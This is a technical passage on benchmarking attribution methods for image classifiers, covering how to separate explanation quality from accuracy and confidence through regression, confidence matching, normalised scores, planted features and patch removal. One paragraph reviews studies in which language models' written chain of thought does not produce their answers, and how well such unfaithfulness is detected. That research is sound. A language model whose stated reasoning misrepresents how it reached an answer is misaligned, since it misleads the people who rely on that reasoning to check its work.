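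Bang and colleagues tested whether accuracy was related to explanation scores across 195 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracies spanned more than 25 percentage points. They scored the heat maps against boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Some highly accurate models had low scores, and some less accurate ones had high scores. The models also differ in architecture, size and training, which may hide any trend. For example, transformers scored lower than convolutional networks under the plain gradient, but Bang and colleagues consider the two families' scores not directly comparable because the gradient often highlights whole rectangular patches in transformers.

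Training enough models to fill accuracy bands takes a lot of compute if the models are large. Karimi and colleagues could use eight bands, including one for just the top 1% of models, because each of their 30,000 networks had only three convolutional layers and about 5,000 parameters.

### Regression on correctness and confidence

Regression can use all the test images, including the ones that some models get wrong. A simple version for the score $E_{im}$ of model $m$ on image $i$ is

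$$E_{im} = \alpha_m + \beta R_{im} + \gamma C_{im} + u_i + \varepsilon_{im}$$

where $R_{im}$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 otherwise, $C_{im}$ is its confidence, $u_i$ measures how easy the image is for all models, and $\varepsilon_{im}$ is the remaining error. The difference between two models' values of $\alpha$ is the gap that correctness, confidence and image difficulty don't account for. Kelly and colleagues used a related model for the sizes of their pixel sets.

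In the earlier example, the scores of models A and B differed only on images that exactly one of them got right, and the correct model always scored 0.25 higher. Without the confidence term, the regression fits these differences exactly with $\beta = 0.25$ and $\alpha_A = \alpha_B$, so it gives the same tie as the jointly correct set.

The regression assumes that being wrong lowers the score equally for both models. If it lowers A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.4, the regression needs a separate $\beta$ for each model, and the estimates become less certain. Training also affects correctness and confidence, so the difference in $\alpha$ is not the total effect of a training method. The formula has no term for the features a model uses to decide, so a model that uses fewer lesions would get a different $\alpha$.

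Regression also hides a lack of overlap. Nourelahi and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 that was far more confident on shared images than the robust version. If almost no image gets similar confidence from both, the regression estimates the difference between the models at equal confidence by extending a straight line into a region with hardly any data.

### Matching by confidence

Matching on confidence shows where the two models' confidences don't overlap. Researchers can start from the images both models classify correctly and keep only those on which the models' confidences differ by less than, say, 0.05. They can also sort the images into confidence bands and compare the models within each band. Both methods hold the image, correctness and approximate confidence fixed, while the models can still differ in the features they use to decide.

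Matching leaves a smaller and less typical sample. For the two ResNets, it would keep mainly images on which the standard network has unusually low confidence or the robust one has unusually high confidence. Keeping only images classified with very high confidence has a similar drawback. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) object that an earlier evaluation used the 250 correctly classified images with the highest confidence, which may not represent the rest.

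Equal confidence doesn't always mean equal evidence, either. Halving a two-class model's log-odds lowers a confidence of 0.98 on an image to 0.875 without changing any prediction or any pixel that the model uses. Matching on confidence would treat the original and rescaled models as different on that image. Calibrating the models first, so that they are right about 90% of the time when their confidence is 0.9, would reduce this problem.

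Confidence bands are most useful for detecting lucky answers. A well-calibrated classifier that guesses between two classes has a confidence near 0.5, so if the gap between two models exists only in the lowest band, lucky answers are a likely cause. Confidence bands won't reveal when a high-confidence answer is based on an accidental background cue.

### Normalising the score

Another approach is to divide a score by the largest value it could have had. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, wanted to compare how much image classifiers rely on the object rather than the background. They added noise to one region at a time and measured the accuracy with a noisy object, $a_{fg}$, and with a noisy background, $a_{bg}$. The difference alone would be misleading, because a model that noise barely affects can't have a large one. They therefore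 defined relative foreground sensitivity as

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_{fg} + a_{bg}}{2}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a model with average accuracy $\bar a$ under noise, so the score runs from −1 to 1. Positive values mean that noise on the object does more harm.

For example, a model with 90% accuracy under object noise and 98% under background noise has an RFS of 0.67. A model with 50% and 66% has an RFS of 0.19, although its gap is twice as large. However, the normalisation is fragile near the extremes. A gap of one percentage point, between accuracies of 99% and 100%, gives the maximum score of 1.

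Moayeri and colleagues froze each pre-trained network and trained a new final layer for ten classes. All the models had over 90% accuracy on the test set, so they were also roughly matched on accuracy. ResNets with adversarial training had much lower foreground sensitivity than standard ones. Contrastive pre-training, which teaches a network to recognise matching pairs, such as two versions of one picture or a picture and its caption, also tended to lower it. Yet Grad-CAM's overlap with the objects was similar across models. Two models could therefore get similar explanation scores but depend on the background to very different degrees.

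The result for adversarial training is surprising, given that Nourelahi and colleagues found that the plain gradient hit the object more often in the robust ResNet-50 than in the standard one. The two studies used different images and tests, but apparently a heat map can be brighter on the object without the model relying on the object more.

The same idea could correct top-n precision for the number of features a classifier uses. A perfect explainer scores about 0.25 on a classifier that uses one lesion out of four, so dividing by the share of the mask that the classifier uses gives 1. An explainer that misses three of the four lesions used by a strong classifier would stay at 0.25, because that classifier uses the whole mask. The correction separates these two cases, which have the same raw score. A value above 1 would mean the explainer marks lesions the classifier ignores. However, the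 correction requires knowing which lesions the classifier uses.

A badly chosen denominator can also bring accuracy back into the score, as happened with tests of chain of thought, the steps language models often write before an answer. These tests ask whether the steps really produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) examined a measure that treats reasoning as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer without it. A weak model that always picks option A looks unfaithful on this measure, so the paper divided the score by how often the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. The share of variance explained by a linear relationship with accuracy ($R^2$) then rose from 0.025 to 0.74. Part of this rise is arithmetic. A model that always answers correctly and one that always picks A both have a raw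 score of 1, but shuffling four options leaves the right letter in place only a quarter of the time, so their normalised scores are 4 and 1 respectively. The paper cautions against using the measure to assess faithfulness. Later work compared such measures with human judgements. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found that higher accuracy does not necessarily bring more faithful reasoning. Using its annotations, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful reasoning led to wrong answers. Whether an answer was wrong predicted unfaithful reasoning with an AUC of 0.70, at least as well as any of the algorithmic measures did. On wrong answers alone, none of those measures was detectably better than chance, while a language model acting as judge reached an AUC of 0.68. A test limited to correct answers would have missed most of the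 unfaithful reasoning and made the measures look better than they are.

### Planting features that a classifier can't do without

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tie accuracy to feature use by changing the data. For a task with two classes, the argument is:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. With $r = 0.5$, the new label is a coin toss.
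2. The original content of the image now predicts the new label with an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$.
3. Alter part of the image according to the new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every positive image.
4. A classifier whose expected accuracy is above the limit in step 2 must be using the alteration.

With $r = 0.5$, the classifier is right half the time on images where it would give the same answer whatever the altered region contained. To reach an overall accuracy of $a$, its answer must therefore depend on that region for at least a share $2a - 1$ of the images, or at least 90% of them when accuracy is 95%.

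The limit depends only on the data, so it holds for every architecture and every kind of pre-training. If a model pre-trained on ImageNet and one pre-trained on MRI both reach 95% on such a dataset, both must be using the planted region. None of the controls above can guarantee that models use this region.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species after randomising the labels and planting one of five alterations, such as a blur, a change of hue or a watermark. Seventy exceeded 95% accuracy. On those 70, nearly all the importance should have fallen inside the altered region, but none of the five explainers tested consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, averaging 69% inside regions that covered 40% of the image.

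Mass accuracy was also tracked during training. In this task, the network provably has to rely more on the planted region as its classification accuracy rises, so mass accuracy should rise too. SHAP showed a clear increase for watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for other explainers and alterations.

The guarantee is only that the classifier uses some part of the region. A network may recognise a watermark from a single letter, so mass accuracy is a safer score here than top-n precision. Zhou and colleagues' masks, like those in XAI-TRIS, also cover the place where a missing feature would have been.

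The argument is about expected accuracy, so results on a small test set can mislead. With $r = 0.8$, a classifier that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most 80%, but it could reach 85% on 200 images about 4% of the time. The original content is also informative when $r$ is above 0.5, so a classifier can use both that content and the planted feature.

Forcing a classifier to use the entire mask requires a different task. In the XOR task, both shapes are necessary. An equivalent for the MRI slices would mix regular and irregular lesions at random and set the label by whether the number of irregular ones is odd. With any one lesion unknown, both labels would be equally likely, so a classifier with near-perfect accuracy would have to use every lesion, though perhaps not every pixel of each. Such a task would be harder to learn and even less like medical practice, and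 it would not show what the same networks do when one lesion is enough.

### Removing parts of the mask

The most direct control is to change the features and see what happens to the output. Hesse and colleagues developed a version for comparing different models on ordinary photographs. They divide each image into 16 patches, blank out one patch at a time, and record how far the logit of the target class drops. The score is the rank correlation between these drops and the total importance the explainer gives each patch:

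$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big(\text{importance of each patch},\ \text{drop for each patch}\big)$$

where $r$ is Spearman's rank correlation and $N$ is the number of images. An explainer loses nothing for leaving out a patch that the classifier doesn't use. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes no ranks, so the score is also insensitive to simple differences in confidence.

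A blanked-out patch may distort the output of a network that wasn't trained on such images. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 explainers on a ResNet-50 and found that their ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels, such as noise, a single value or a local average. Hesse and colleagues reduce this dependence by first fine-tuning every model on images, half of which have one random patch blanked out. After this fine-tuning, the ranking of explainers hardly depended on the replacement. Rankings with random noise and with blurring correlated at 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking for a constant value.

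The fine-tuning takes about seven hours for a ResNet-50 and changes the model under test. Hesse and colleagues found that the change was small, with an average difference in confidence of 0.049 between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. But fine-tuning also made the network more robust to missing evidence, raising its accuracy with the most damaging patch removed from 42% to 54%. In a study of pre-training, giving every model the same 30 further rounds of training could also erase some of the difference the researchers want to measure.

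By this score, explanations were more faithful for VGG-16 than for ResNet-50 and least faithful for a vision transformer. They became less faithful as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and more accurate models tended to score lower. In the MRI study by Oliveira and colleagues, scores rose with accuracy. The two findings are compatible because Oliveira and colleagues compared heat maps with the lesions, whereas Hesse and colleagues compared them with the model's own responses.

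Two weaknesses remain. The difference between logits would be a better measure than the logit of one class, as the two probes built by Gairola and colleagues show. Removing one patch at a time also misses redundant evidence, as it did with the graph motifs.

With planted lesions, researchers can remove every combination and average each lesion's effect over all of them, as Shapley values do. If either of two lesions is sufficient on its own, each would then get half the credit. A slice with $k$ lesions has $2^k$ versions, which is 32 for five lesions. If slices with three, four and five lesions are equally common, the 2,371 shared slices would need about 44,000 predictions per model, which takes little compute once the slices exist. But the classifiers were trained only on slices with three to five lesions, so most of these versions would be unlike their training data, which is a harder problem.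 Training every model from the start on slices with one to five lesions would solve most of this, but it would change the task slightly.

### When joint correctness is enough

For a claim about explanation quality, the jointly correct set is sufficient if the models use the same features on it, to the same extent and with similar confidence. The extent matters because a classifier that takes 90% of its evidence from one lesion differs from one that weighs four lesions equally. When these conditions hold, a perfect explainer would produce nearly the same heat map for each model, so a gap in the scores must come from how the explainer handles the models' internals. The two probes of Gairola and colleagues meet the conditions exactly, and their scores differ only because LRP treats their logits differently.

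How likely the condition is to hold depends on what the benchmark compares:

| Comparison | Is joint correctness enough? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Several explainers on one model | Yes, for ranking them on that model's correct answers | A second model that uses different features, to see whether the ranking changes |
| Random seeds of one model | Only if the task leaves little choice of features | Many seeds, the spread of their scores, and removal of parts of the mask |
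| Fine-tuning depths | No, because depth changes both accuracy and features | Accuracy bands, equal learning rates where possible, and removal of parts of the mask |
| Architectures | No, because explainers may work differently on each | An explainer that only alters the input, a check on confidence, and removal of parts of the mask |
| Pre-training schemes | No, because models may keep different features after fine-tuning | Accuracy matching at several levels, the same loss for the final layer, several kinds of explainer, and removal of parts of the mask |

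In the last three rows, a dataset with planted features that models need for accurate classification can replace part of the removal test, because high accuracy then proves that every model uses those features. Someone who only wants to know which training method leads to higher scores overall can skip these controls and compare averages over all test images.

A benchmark that uses the restriction should report:

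- **Size of the set:** the number of jointly correct images, their share of the test set and of each class, and the trained models that define the set.
- **Results on all samples:** the same scores for the full test set, with misclassified images also shown separately. A lead that disappears on the shared images came from wrong predictions or from the harder images.
- **Results by model pair:** the scores on the images that each pair gets right, with the size of each set, so that one weak model can't decide which images count for everyone else.
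- **Accuracy and confidence:** each model's overall accuracy and its average confidence on the shared images.
- **Feature use:** how much each model's output changes when parts of the mask are missing, or a plain statement that nobody measured this.
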